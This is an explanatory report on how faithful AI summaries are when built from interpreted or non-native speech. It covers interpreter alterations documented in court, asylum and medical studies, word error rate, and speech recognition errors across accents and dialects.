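# Faithfulness of AI Summaries Built from Interpreted and Non-Native Speech Transcripts

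## From spoken words to an AI summary

An AI summary of interpreted or non-native speech is a short text that a language model (a program trained to generate text) writes from a record of what someone said through an interpreter, in a second language or in a dialect. Some of these summaries reach people who make decisions about the speaker. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), for example, describes a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the staff who decide the claims. Researchers have also built systems that summarise meetings and conversations between patients and physicians, as *Leveraging Large Text Corpora for End-to-End Speech Summarization* (2023) notes.

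The model usually works from a text that may already differ from what the speaker said. An interpreter may have translated the words, a typist or program has transcribed them, and another program may have translated the transcript. Interpreters sometimes alter testimony, and errors accumulate from one step to the next. Whether anyone can check the summary later depends on which steps took place, in what order, and what recording survives.

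### The stages

The chain starts with the source speech, which is what the person said in their own language or variety. An interpreter then repeats each utterance in the other language, and this spoken version is called the rendition. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses while the interpreter gives the rendition, often from notes. US federal courts require this mode for testimony from the witness stand, according to *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court*, a guide for interpreters from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The interpreter speaks in the first person, so the court hears "I saw him" rather than "he says that he saw him". In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, typically in a whisper to a defendant who needs to follow the hearing.

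Interpreters reword speech by design. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts instructs them to avoid word-for-word translation where it would sound unnatural, and to preserve the meaning, intention, tone and form of the original. Speech is sometimes interpreted twice. The same office's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* calls this relay interpreting, which courts use when nobody available can interpret a rare language directly into English. For example, one interpreter translates Mixtec, an indigenous language of Mexico, into Spanish, and another translates the Spanish into English.

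The transcript is the written text of the speech or of the rendition, produced by a person or by automatic speech recognition (ASR) software. The software matches the sound against patterns it has learned from recordings paired with text, and outputs the words that fit best. When the sound is unclear, it may still output a fluent sentence. Human and ASR transcripts both lose most of the intonation and emphasis.

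Machine translation software can take the interpreter's place. The software first transcribes the speech in its original language and then translates the transcript, so someone who reads that language can compare the two texts. An interpreter, by contrast, translates before the speech is transcribed, so the transcript may contain none of the original language.

The summary is the last stage. Older systems were mostly extractive, meaning they copied out key sentences. Current ones are mostly abstractive. A language model receives the transcript with an instruction to summarise it and writes new sentences. In their survey *Summarizing Speech*, Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues (2025) found that most systems for summarising speech are cascades, in which each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. The summarising model in a cascade therefore cannot check a strange word against the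 audio.

The alternative is an end-to-end system, which summarises audio without a transcript. It can use tone of voice and avoids transcription errors in the ordinary sense, but training one takes many recordings paired with summaries, which *Leveraging Large Text Corpora for End-to-End Speech Summarization* describes as costly and scarce. According to Retkowski and colleagues, general models that accept audio had made the approach much easier to try by 2025. They also cite an experiment in which people who listened to the speech wrote more factually consistent summaries than people who read transcripts, so using the audio probably helps. But if an end-to-end system handles only English, and the English in the recording is the interpreter's, it still summarises the interpreter's rendition.

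### Four settings and the recordings they leave

The stages combine differently from one setting to another. These are the usual routes where an AI model writes the summary:

| Setting | Route | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Court hearing, witness with interpreter | Source speech → rendition → transcript → summary | Not guaranteed; in US federal courts a judge may order one |
| Asylum interview with interpreter | Source speech → rendition → transcript or notes → summary | Audio, as a rule, in the EU and the UK |
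| Medical visit with interpreter | Source speech → rendition → ASR transcript → draft note | Varies with the clinic and the software |
| Meeting held in a second language | Source speech → ASR transcript → summary | Common, if the participants choose to record |

In a US federal court, the interpreter's rendition is the record. Norton Tooby warns in the defence manual *Criminal Defense of Immigrants* that the court reporter's transcript will contain only the English questions and answers, without the witness's own words or the question as the witness heard it. He advises lawyers to tape the interpretation so that another interpreter can compare the two languages if there is an appeal. Under the Court Interpreters Act, reproduced by Justia, a party can ask the judge to require a sound recording of an interpreted proceeding, and the judge must consider factors that include the interpreter's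 qualifications and experience. In Saint Lucia, the statute, in the text from the Attorney General's Chambers, directs the transcriber to take down non-English answers only in the words of an interpreter.

The same courts handle recorded evidence, such as a telephone call in a foreign language, differently. Someone writes out the original words and then translates them, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts treats as a separate task from interpreting. The original survives, but jurors may not rely on their own understanding of it. Where the parties do not dispute the translation, the Ninth Circuit's *Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language*, a model instruction for judges to read aloud, tells jurors to accept the translation and disregard any different meaning of the original words.

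EU asylum law gives the recording more weight. The *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025), published by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), explains that audio recording of the personal interview is mandatory and that the applicant cannot opt out. In the asylum procedure itself, authorities can choose between a factual report, a transcript made during the interview and a transcript made from the recording. Either transcript contains the applicant's statements as the interpreter translated them. The applicant can usually comment on mistakes, including wrong translations. If doubts remain about what the applicant said, the recording must be consulted with an interpreter's help, and it then prevails over the written text.

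The EUAA also lists requirements for transcription software, which must recognise the official language that the interviewer and interpreter speak, including its regional accents. The list does not include the applicant's language, so software that meets every requirement may still transcribe only the interpreter's version of the applicant's words. If the applicant uses sign language, even the audio recording captures only the interpreter's spoken version, not the signing.

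Most UK asylum interviews take place by video call, and the caseworker makes notes in an "interview record", according to the government's page *Claim asylum in the UK*. Under the Home Office's *Asylum interviews* guidance, the ministry keeps a typed transcript and the audio, and deletes the video at once. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study from the University of Birmingham, reports that the transcript is sometimes only the caseworker's notes and not a full verbatim record. The Home Office guidance tells caseworkers to read the transcript back to the claimant only in exceptional circumstances, and one reason it gives is that the record may have summarised a particularly long answer. The minister Norris (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the ministry's AI tool takes these existing transcripts as its input. The tool can therefore be summarising a passage that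 a caseworker had already condensed while typing.

Medical visits are less uniform. Interpreters there may work consecutively, according to the American Translators Association's *Guide to Buying Interpreting Services*. If the clinic uses an AI scribe, software that records the visit and drafts the clinician's note, the microphone picks up the patient and the interpreter in turn. Depending on the product, the scribe may transcribe both languages or only one, and it may keep the audio or delete it after drafting the note.

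A meeting held in a second language normally has no interpreter, so the source speech is the participants' own words, in a language they may not fully command. The main risks are that the software mistranscribes accented speech or that a speaker's words do not quite express what they meant. Participants can listen again if they kept the recording, and unlike the asylum applicant, they can usually read the summary themselves.

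### Faithfulness and coverage

Researchers commonly judge a summary on its faithfulness and coverage. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as whether the text supports the information in the summary, and coverage as whether the summary captures the important information in the text. For interpreted speech, the "text" could be either the transcript or what the speaker actually said. A summary is faithful to the transcript if the transcript supports every statement in it, and faithful to the speaker if what the speaker actually said does.

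In an invented example, a man in an asylum interview says in Spanish, "La policía vino a buscarme en marzo, pero yo ya me había ido" (the police came looking for me in March, but I had already left). The interpreter says in English, "The police came looking for me in March, and then I left." The caseworker types that sentence word for word. A language model then writes, "The claimant left after the police came looking for him in March."

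The summary matches the transcript, but the man actually said that he left before the police came. If a bus ticket in his file shows that he travelled in February, it fits his account but contradicts the summary, and he may have to explain an inconsistency he didn't introduce. Conversely, if the model had seen the ticket and guessed that the man left first, its sentence would match what he said, but a checker with only the interview transcript would count it as an error.

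Coverage is separate from faithfulness. A summary that mentioned only the police visit would be faithful to both the transcript and the speaker, but it would leave out the man's departure. Coverage checks, too, will miss a fact that the interpreter dropped if the checker takes the list of important facts from the transcript.

The scoring method of Sung and colleagues shows how one can turn these definitions into numbers. They used the language model GPT-4o to break a summary into single facts, and a smaller model to test whether the conversation supports each one:

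Faithfulness = supported facts in the summary ÷ all facts in the summary

Coverage = important facts that appear in the summary ÷ important facts in the conversation

In their experiments on telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, software transcribed and translated each call before GPT-4o summarised it in about 200 words. The researchers scored the summary against a correct English version of the call rather than the faulty text GPT-4o had received. This comes much closer to measuring faithfulness to the speaker, although the correct version is a human translation of a human transcript. The faithfulness score is also lenient. In a test on labelled English conversations, at the setting the researchers chose, the smaller model recognised 92.2% of supported statements but only 39.7% of unsupported ones. They found questionable labels in that test set, so the second figure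 may be too low.

Retkowski and colleagues found that most human evaluations of speech summaries rely on transcripts alone, and that as of 2025 no automatic judge worked from the audio. A good score from such an evaluation is evidence that the summary is faithful to the transcript, but the transcript itself may contain errors.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). One compares the transcript with a correct one and counts three kinds of mistake:

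WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower figure is better.

Suppose a witness says "I did not see him on the fifth", and the software leaves out "not", which reverses the meaning. The correct sentence has eight words and the transcript has one deletion, so the WER is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. Leaving out "the" instead would give the same WER but mislead hardly any readers.

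Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* that WER ignores the type and importance of each word and cannot predict how well a later task such as summarising will go. WER is still useful for comparing two programs on the same recordings, or one program on two groups of speakers. For interpreted speech, the meaning of a WER also depends on whose words the software transcribed. If it transcribed the interpreter, a WER of zero means that the transcript matches the interpreter's words exactly, but the interpretation may still be wrong.

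### Doubt about words, meaning and truth

Readers of a summary may doubt what the person said, what the person meant, or whether it is true, and the witness's sentence can raise all three doubts. Replaying the recording may settle whether the witness said "fifth" or "fifteenth". Even when every word is clear, readers may not know whether "see" meant catching sight of the man or meeting him, particularly if the witness's own language has a single verb for both. Resolving that takes the witness or someone who knows the language. A recording of the testimony cannot show whether the witness really did not see the man.

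The faithfulness of a summary depends on whether it preserves what the speaker said and meant, not on whether the speaker told the truth. A faithful summary of a lie contains the lie, and the court or caseworker must still judge the account. Readers can easily confuse doubts about wording or meaning with doubts about whether the account is reliable. If a summary notes that a date is uncertain because the audio was poor, a hurried reader may think the witness was unsure of the date or was being evasive.

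## What interpreters change before the words are written down

Researchers who compare recordings of speakers with what their interpreters said find omissions, additions and changes of meaning or tone, even among well-trained interpreters. Many of these differences are harmless, and some help the listener. Others change a reported symptom or an important detail of an asylum claim, and the changed version then appears in a transcript of the interpretation as the speaker's own words.

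### Kinds of change

Interpreters can leave content out, add to it or replace it, sometimes all in one sentence. At a clinic in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, a patient said there was something "gooey" in their eye and that it itched. The interpreter told the doctor that the patient's eyes were a little itchy, a little blurry and "a little distressed". The doctor heard nothing about the discharge but heard about blurred vision, which the patient had not mentioned.

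An interpreter can suggest a detail in a question and then report it as something the speaker said. Määttä, Puumala and Ylikomi (2020), in *Linguistic, psychological and epistemic vulnerability in asylum procedures*, compared video recordings of three Finnish asylum interviews with the typed records. In one, an Iraqi woman said in Arabic that her husband had hit her and she had fallen against the edge of a wall. The interpreter asked whether the blow had landed on her face. She replied that he had pushed her, and when the interpreter repeated the suggestion, she described her fall. The interpreter then told the official in Finnish that the husband had hit her in the face and that her head had struck the edge of a door. The official typed both details into the record, although the woman had said neither.

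Interpreters alter questions too, which can change what an answer means. In a dementia assessment described in *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a health professional asked in Swedish whether the patient had lost interest in their looks. The interpreter turned this into an Arabic statement, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no, and the interpreter passed on the "no" accurately. Someone reading only the Swedish side would take the "no" as a direct answer to the professional's question, which the patient never heard.

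Changes in politeness and register affect how a speaker comes across, even when the facts stay the same. One interpreter told the anthropologist Anthony Good that they found themselves "brushing up" applicants' ungrammatical speech, because listeners might otherwise blame the interpreter for the mistakes. The interpreter then realised that the same applicant might sound much less coherent at an appeal with a different interpreter. Good (2025), in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*, also quotes an exchange from Pöllabauer's study of Austrian asylum interviews. An official asked an applicant to name a river after he had already said he couldn't. "I tell you I don't know the name of the river!" he answered. The interpreter said only, "I don't know the name", which removed both his irritation and the reminder that he had already answered.

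Interpreters sometimes switch from the first person to the third. In another of the Austrian interviews, an official suspected that an applicant had used a sheet of notes to memorise a false story. The interpreter changed the official's "I get the impression" to "The officer has the impression" and made the accusation vaguer. When an interpreter changes an applicant's "I" to "he", a reader may be unsure whether "he" is the applicant or someone in the applicant's story. The switch can also mix the interpreter's observations with the testimony. When a Georgian man broke down in one of the Finnish interviews, it was the interpreter who said that the man wanted to go out. The official recorded that he "wants to take a break", which Määttä and colleagues thought made him seem far more in control than he looks on the video.

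Interpreters can easily drop expressions such as "well", "I think" and "sort of". Linguists call words like "well" and "now" discourse markers, because they show how an utterance relates to what came before. Hedges such as "I think" show how sure the speaker is. If a witness says "I think it was the fifth" and the interpreter says "It was the fifth", the date is the same but the witness sounds more certain than they were. If the date turns out to be wrong, the mistake will look worse than it should.

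Finally, interpreters sometimes summarise. Asylum decision makers told Bolt, then the UK's borders inspector, that some interpreters condensed what applicants said in claims involving sexuality or gender identity (*An inspection of the Home Office's use of language services*, 2020). The Iraqi woman and her interpreter exchanged several turns before he told the official anything, and his rendition also included information from earlier in the interview. An AI model that later summarises such a record has to choose the important points from a version the interpreter has already shortened.

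### Court and police studies

*The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), by the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson, was the first large study of how such changes affect a trial. She recorded more than 100 hours of Spanish–English proceedings in US federal, state and municipal courts and found that interpreters often changed the style of testimony, for example by dropping polite forms of address or making casual speech more formal. They also interrupted to clarify questions and answers. Good cites her conclusion that the interpreter is "an active verbal participant" in the hearing, although courts expect the interpreter to be invisible.

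She then tested whether style mattered to listeners. More than 500 mock jurors heard recordings of interpreted testimony with the same content, either with or without the witness's polite forms. They rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept the polite forms. The experiment is good evidence that interpreters change impressions of a witness, but weaker evidence that they change verdicts, because the mock jurors rated a recorded voice without the other evidence or the deliberation of a real trial.

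Sandra Hale did similar work with recordings of Spanish–English hearings in the local courts of New South Wales, Australia. Interpreters often left "well", "now" and "you see" out of lawyers' questions. In cross-examination these words can signal a challenge, so the witness heard a milder question than the lawyer had asked. Interpreters also changed the hesitations and hedges in the answers, which could make a witness sound more or less certain in English than in Spanish.

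The method of interpreting may matter even when the interpreter is accurate. Hale and colleagues showed a simulated trial to 447 mock jurors in 2017, with the accused speaking either English or Spanish through an interpreter. According to Delahunty's *Interpreting in interrogations and in court* (2019), the accused seemed more credible with consecutive interpreting, and about as credible with simultaneous interpreting as with no interpreter. She also reports that interpreters' word choices have changed how guilty a suspect seems.

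Training appears to reduce these problems. *Interactional management in a simulated police interview* (Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk, 2020) describes an experiment in which 100 trained interpreters and untrained bilinguals in the Sydney area each interpreted between English and Spanish in a police interview performed by actors. Earlier comparisons had concentrated on the accuracy of the content, but the researchers looked at skills such as managing the conversation. The same team reported in 2018 that trained interpreters did significantly better than untrained bilinguals.

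However, experiments by Ewens, Vrij and colleagues in several countries, including the UK, Russia, South Korea and the US, found that untrained bilinguals did just as well. One likely reason for the difference is that some researchers call anyone who interprets an "interpreter", whereas the Australian team studied people with substantial training. The Australian results are therefore more relevant to a court that requires qualifications than to an agency that hires any fluent speaker.

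### Error counts in medicine

Medical researchers have counted errors more systematically, and they usually report separately the errors that could affect a patient's care. In a 2003 analysis of Spanish-speaking families' visits to a paediatric clinic, Glenn Flores and colleagues found an average of 31 errors per visit, about half of them omissions. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* puts the share of errors with potential consequences at 63%. The share was 53% for trained interpreters and 77% for untrained ones.

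Flores's later study covered 57 visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports that it found 1,884 errors, 18% of which had potential clinical consequences. The share was 12% for professional interpreters and 22% for untrained ones, according to *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*. Among professionals, the share was 2% for those with more than 100 hours of training and 12% for those with less.

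Another group deliberately chose easier conditions. In 2007 and 2008, it recorded 38 routine visits in five languages at the Pacific Northwest clinic. All 16 interpreters had at least five years' service and had passed language tests, and the doctors already knew their patients. The group excluded visits likely to involve emotional topics or a new diagnosis. Even so, interpreters altered 31% of utterances. The rate of clinically significant alterations was 5%, with 4% harming communication and 1% helping it.

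Pham and colleagues had earlier found much worse figures at the same medical centre, in conferences between intensive-care staff and patients' families. The interpreters came from an agency, and the doctors did not know the patients. *How effective is communication in the ICU* reports that interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, including 61 of the 103 spoken by relatives. Of the alterations whose effect on the conference the researchers judged, 93% interfered with its goals and 7% helped.

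| Setting | All errors or alterations | Those with potential consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric clinic, 2003 study | 31 per visit | 63% of errors |
| Children's emergency departments | 1,884 in 57 visits, or 33 per visit | 18% of errors |
| Routine clinic visits | 31% of utterances | 5% of utterances |
| Intensive-care family conferences | 55% of passages | 78% of alterations |

The last column mixes two measures, so the 5% looks more exceptional than it is. At the routine clinic, roughly one alteration in six was clinically significant (5 ÷ 31). In intensive care, 55% of passages were altered and 78% of those alterations were potentially significant, so about 43% of all passages contained a potentially significant change. The gap between 5% and 43% is still large, and it probably reflects differences in the interpreters, the subject matter and how the researchers judged significance.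 Asylum interviews are more like the intensive-care conferences, because they are often distressing and the participants usually don't know each other. But the figures come from medicine, so they can't be taken as an error rate for asylum interviews.

Omissions were the most common alteration at the routine clinic too, affecting 16% of utterances. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* notes that in recordings of Spanish, Hmong and Japanese interpreting, interpreters also made many omissions and inserted their own views. Omissions are particularly hard to notice afterwards because the English transcript usually has no gap where the missing words should be. An AI scribe that works from the English side can only repeat the incomplete version.

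### The limits of word-for-word interpreting

Official instructions often call for more than an interpreter can deliver. The Home Office's code of conduct, as Good quotes it, requires interpreters to keep every element of the message and stay "as close to verbatim as English allows". The tribunals' handbook calls for the witness's "exact words". Good objects that this assumes each word has exactly one equivalent in the other language. He gives a Tamil sentence that begins, word for word, "A woman, a chicken having stolen, having eaten", and reaches its main verb only at the end, so the interpreter has to rearrange it completely to produce ordinary English.

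Some words have no good equivalent in the other language. In one of the Finnish interviews, the official asked a Russian woman whether she preferred the Finnish word *lesbo* or *homo*. She answered in Russian that "lesbian" sounded harsh to her and that "gay" was perhaps better. No Finnish word would have reproduced her answer exactly. Finnish has borrowed "gay" from English, but people rarely use it to describe themselves, so the interpreter chose *homo*, which can refer to men or women. The official recorded this as her preferred term, but the decision called her a lesbian anyway. She was granted asylum, so the choice of word did not lose her the case.

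An interpreter who translates accurately but explains nothing can also leave people misunderstanding each other. An interpreter at the Pacific Northwest clinic correctly passed on a doctor's recommendation of a second eye operation, then added that the patient had a problem with funding and might need a social worker. The researchers counted this as an alteration, but a helpful one. Good describes a similar difficulty in asylum hearings, where officials ask applicants whether they could have moved elsewhere in their country. Before Romania joined the EU, some Romanian applicants said only that they could not, without explaining that moving required a residence visa from the police they were fleeing. A Romanian interpreter might know this, but a judge could rebuke her for giving evidence if she said so.

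Määttä and colleagues make a related point about the Iraqi woman. Her interpreter attributed things to her that she hadn't said, but his questions and attention also seem to have helped her describe a traumatic event while the official was typing. With a stricter interpreter, the record might have been more accurate, but she might have said much less.

These examples are a good reason not to treat every departure from the original as a mistake, but they give weaker support to additions that the interpreter doesn't disclose. The interpreter at the clinic spoke as herself when she mentioned accompanying the patient to an appointment, so the doctor could tell whose information it was. The official in Finland had no way to tell that the interpreter had added the blow to the face. The tribunals' handbook allows interpreters to interrupt for clarification or to point out a cultural reference that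 the court may have missed. If they do so openly, and the transcriber labels the remark as the interpreter's, the record can include the explanation without attributing it to the witness.

### Different interpreters, different accounts

According to Good, an asylum applicant in the UK usually has at least three interpreters, one each for the screening interview, the main interview and the appeal hearing. Medical examinations and meetings with lawyers often bring the total to five or more. Each interpreter may choose a different but reasonable translation, and officials who compare the English versions may see a contradiction.

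In one appeal that Good observed, a Tamil man gave 21 September as the date he reached Colombo. The government's representative pointed out that he had said August in his interview. The man agreed that it was August, went back to September, then said he must have forgotten. Good suggests that he may have used the Tamil month Avani, which runs from the middle of August to the middle of September. One interpreter could have translated it as August and the other as September. Nobody in court raised the possibility, although the man's solicitor spoke Tamil.

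In another appeal, the representative asked a man whether he had one brother in the Tamil Tigers, an armed separatist group. Tamil has separate words for an older and a younger brother, so the interpreter asked about both, and the man said he had one of each. The interpreter rendered this as "two brothers". The representative had understood from the earlier interview that only one had joined, and stressed the difference in his closing argument. In a third appeal, the position of bayonet wounds on the appellant's lower limbs was in dispute, and the everyday Tamil word *kal* can mean foot or leg.

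Good could follow the Tamil at the hearings but had not heard the earlier interviews, so these explanations are plausible but unproven. They also come from cases he happened to observe, so they cannot establish how often such confusion occurs. Still, they show that a contradiction between two English records is poor evidence that the Tamil accounts contradicted each other.

The borders inspectorate found a case in which the Home Office had refused asylum to a Kurdish man partly because he seemed to say both that he was returning from work on a certain day and that he had not gone to work. He blamed a misunderstanding with the interpreter. A judge found inaccuracies in the translation and allowed his appeal.

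Nobody knows how common such cases are. Between April 2016 and March 2019, applicants appealed against 40,584 asylum decisions and won 16,553 of the appeals. The Home Office could not tell inspectors how often problems with language had been raised in appeals. It had reviewed 175 appeal decisions for another purpose and said that interpreter performance had not emerged as a theme. That is some evidence against a widespread problem, but judges did not consistently mention mistranslations in their decisions.

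Inspectors also found weaknesses in how the ministry matched interpreters with applicants. Of the 290 Arabic interpreters in its database, 222 had no dialect listed, and booking staff told inspectors they did not encourage requests for a particular dialect. Caseworkers said they rarely got an interpreter with the wrong language or dialect, but 16 of the 35 organisations and individuals who sent evidence to the inspectorate raised the problem. In a sample of 100 case files, the records for 64 main interviews did not show whether the interpreter spoke the requested dialect.

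The Home Office's monitoring could not settle the matter. Interviewers rated interpreters on forms, and about 85% of the overall ratings were "Excellent" or "No concerns". But an interviewer who doesn't speak the applicant's language can judge little more than punctuality, manner and whether the English makes sense. One interviewer who did speak the language reported that an interpreter was "adding lines" and mentioning things the applicant had not said. The unit responsible asked for more details, got no reply to two emails and took no further action. These findings date from 2019, and the Home Office may have changed its procedures since.

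The Home Office tells caseworkers to approach apparent inconsistencies "with care" when an interpreter is involved. Mulhaire, a translation graduate writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, notes that it gives them little help recognising which ones came from the interpreting. The same problem affects the ministry's AI summarising tool from the start.

### Correcting a record that contains only the rendition

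Official records often contain only the interpreter's rendition because the people who type and read them usually know only the official language. A bilingual record would need a second transcriber and probably a translator. Courts also want all jurors to decide on the same evidence, even if some of them understand the witness's language. In the Finnish interviews, the official watched the screen while typing what the interpreter said, and the interpreter's unusual Finnish often went into the record unchanged.

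This makes later correction difficult. Someone who suspects a mistranslation cannot check the original words on paper, and the applicant's later denial may look like a change of story. Good found that lawyers seldom challenge the interpreting during a hearing, partly because an independent person who knows both languages is rarely present. Complaints afterwards usually get little attention. Appeals to higher courts mostly concern points of law and the applicant rarely attends, so the judges work from written English in which any earlier ambiguity may have disappeared.

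In a read-back, an interpreter translates the written record aloud so that the speaker can correct it. Since November 2024, the tribunal that hears UK asylum appeals has required a read-back for witness statements written in English if the witness doesn't understand English. The witness and the interpreter must both sign to confirm it. Read-back is no longer routine at Home Office interviews.

Read-back gives the speaker a chance to catch omissions and typing errors, but it is unreliable. The Finnish authorities had the Iraqi woman's record translated back to her at the end of a three-and-a-half-hour interview, and the blow to the face and the door both stayed in the record. She may have been tired, or may not have thought the details important. If the same interpreter does the read-back, he may also correct his mistake aloud without noticing. For example, he could read the Finnish word for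 "door" but say the Arabic word for "wall", because that is what he remembers her saying. The woman would then hear nothing wrong, and "door" would stay in the record.

A check interpreter listens to another interpreter and points out mistakes while there is still time to fix them. In one interview in the inspectorate's files, a Hindi speaker's legal representative had brought a check interpreter, who corrected the Home Office interpreter several times. The applicant also said that he did not understand the Home Office interpreter. A manager allowed the check interpreter to help, but the interview continued with the Home Office interpreter. The Home Office refused the claim, and inspectors found no sign that it had considered whether the interview was reliable. The Home Office replied that the representative had five working days to send in corrections.

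Even this limited check was unusual. An applicant's own interpreter can normally comment only at the end of a Home Office interview, according to Good, and legal aid cuts have made it harder to pay for one. Tribunal judges check that the appellant and the court interpreter understand each other, but the suggested test is to ask how the appellant travelled to court that morning. Two people could manage that conversation and still struggle with a political argument or an account of torture.

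An audio recording is the best basis for a later correction, because another interpreter can replay the original words. Organisations told the inspectorate that recordings played at tribunals had revealed subtle mistranslations that harmed claims. Home Office managers suggested random checks of interpreting, or having a second interpreter listen to selected recordings, and Bolt urged the Home Office to explore these options properly.

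The recording has to capture the interviewee's own words, though. Määttä and colleagues filmed their interviews with two cameras but could not hear what the Georgian man said in the passage they analysed, because he spoke softly, the microphone was badly placed, and the official's typing drowned him out. According to his record, attackers hit his wife "a little on the neck", and the researchers could not check whether "a little" was his phrase or the interpreter's. Audio also misses gestures. The Iraqi woman answered some questions partly by moving her arms, which is visible on the Finnish video but would be lost in the UK's audio-only recordings.

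A fluent mistranslation gives an English-speaking caseworker no reason to replay the recording, and the applicant may not learn of the error until the refusal letter arrives. In the Kurdish man's case, the Home Office said it would first have learned of the problem from the judge's decision. It did not pass that decision on to the unit that manages its interpreters.

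## How accents, dialects and hesitations are mis-transcribed

A transcript can contain words that nobody said even when the interpreting was accurate or there was no interpreter. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others, and it sometimes inserts whole sentences where the speaker paused. Professional transcribers also make serious mistakes with dialect. Most of the research concerns English, but many interpreters speak English with an accent too. If the software mistranscribes an interpreter, the error enters the record of the speaker's testimony.

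### How a recogniser chooses its words

Recognition software first cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at different frequencies in each slice. A neural network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts, then estimates which speech sounds the slices match. Many words sound alike and speakers rarely pause between them, so the same sounds often fit several word sequences. The software therefore also estimates which sequences are likely.

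*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) explains that traditional speech recognition systems split the work between two models. The acoustic model scores how well the words fit the sound, and the language model scores how likely the words are in that order. University of Washington slides illustrate the second score with the phrase "the dog jumped over the ___", which has a perplexity of 3 if "fence", "box" and "stick" are the only reasonable endings. Perplexity measures how many continuations are plausible, so it is low when the next word is easy to predict.

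The software keeps a list of candidate transcripts and picks the one with the best combined score:

Score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term is the fit with the sound and the second is the likelihood of the words. Suppose a man says "My father sold vines". In many South Asian accents "v" and "w" sound nearly the same, and English speakers mention selling wine far more often than selling vines. With invented numbers, and the likelihood of "vines" set to 1, the scores might look like this:

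| Accent and candidate | Fit with the sound | Likelihood of the words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar accent, "vines" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Familiar accent, "wines" | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar accent, "vines" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar accent, "wines" | 0.40 | 10 | 4.00 |

With the unfamiliar accent, "vines" still fits the sound slightly better, but "wines" gets a much higher overall score because it makes a more common phrase. The output is a normal English sentence, so a reader has no reason to question it. The same preference for common phrases often helps accented speakers. If someone pronounces "three" as "tree", the language model makes "I have three children" the more likely transcript.

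Accents affect more than single consonants. Mu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction*, note that speakers also link, weaken or drop sounds. If the training recordings contained few speakers with a particular accent, the software may have no candidate that fits the sound well, and it then relies more on what people usually say.

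Newer systems combine both jobs in one network. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can download. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on the audio. Each piece depends on both the audio and the text already written, so a wrong word can lead to others. If the decoder has wrongly written "sold wines", for example, "to restaurants" becomes more likely than "to farmers".

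Developers can also give the list of candidates to a large language model to produce a corrected transcript. Mu and colleagues point out that such a model normally receives only text, with no information about how the speaker pronounced the words. They added pronunciation data and trained the model separately on each accent. On a collection of accented English, the WER was 67% lower than with unmodified Whisper. Developers need enough recordings of each accent to do the same, and those are often scarce.

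### Error rates by accent and dialect

The accent gap depends heavily on the product. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice-AI company Hume, compared WER for native and non-native English speakers. The difference ranged from 2.15 percentage points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, or roughly one extra error in every 12 words. The study also found signs that developers had tuned leading recognisers to do well on public tests, which makes published scores a poor guide to how a product will do with a particular group of speakers.

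Newer transcription software has not reliably narrowed the accuracy gap between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average word error rate (WER). The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the British and Irish recordings, the gap widened again with each of the last four releases.

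Some new speech recognisers did far worse than older ones. On one list of simple sentences, the word error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. Meta had designed MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages but had not tested it on a range of English accents. Only 12 of the 61 English tests that developers reported for the systems in the study covered accent diversity. An organisation that switches to a newer recogniser should therefore retest with its own speakers.

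Comparing the standard accent with the one transcribed least accurately exaggerates the gap for a typical accented speaker. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than an interview. Even some of the latest systems had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

Dialects cause similar problems for people whose first language is English. In a study by Wassink and colleagues in the US Pacific Northwest, cited in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), white speakers had the lowest error rates, followed by African American speakers, then speakers of Yakama English, a Native American variety, and Chicano English. The difference is much larger for Jamaican Patois, a creole with its own grammar and largely English vocabulary. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites a WER of 89% for the large version of Whisper, which makes the transcript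 useless. A smaller version reached 30% after further training on Patois recordings. The team that trained it had collected only about 43 hours of recordings, so a modest amount of suitable data can help a great deal.

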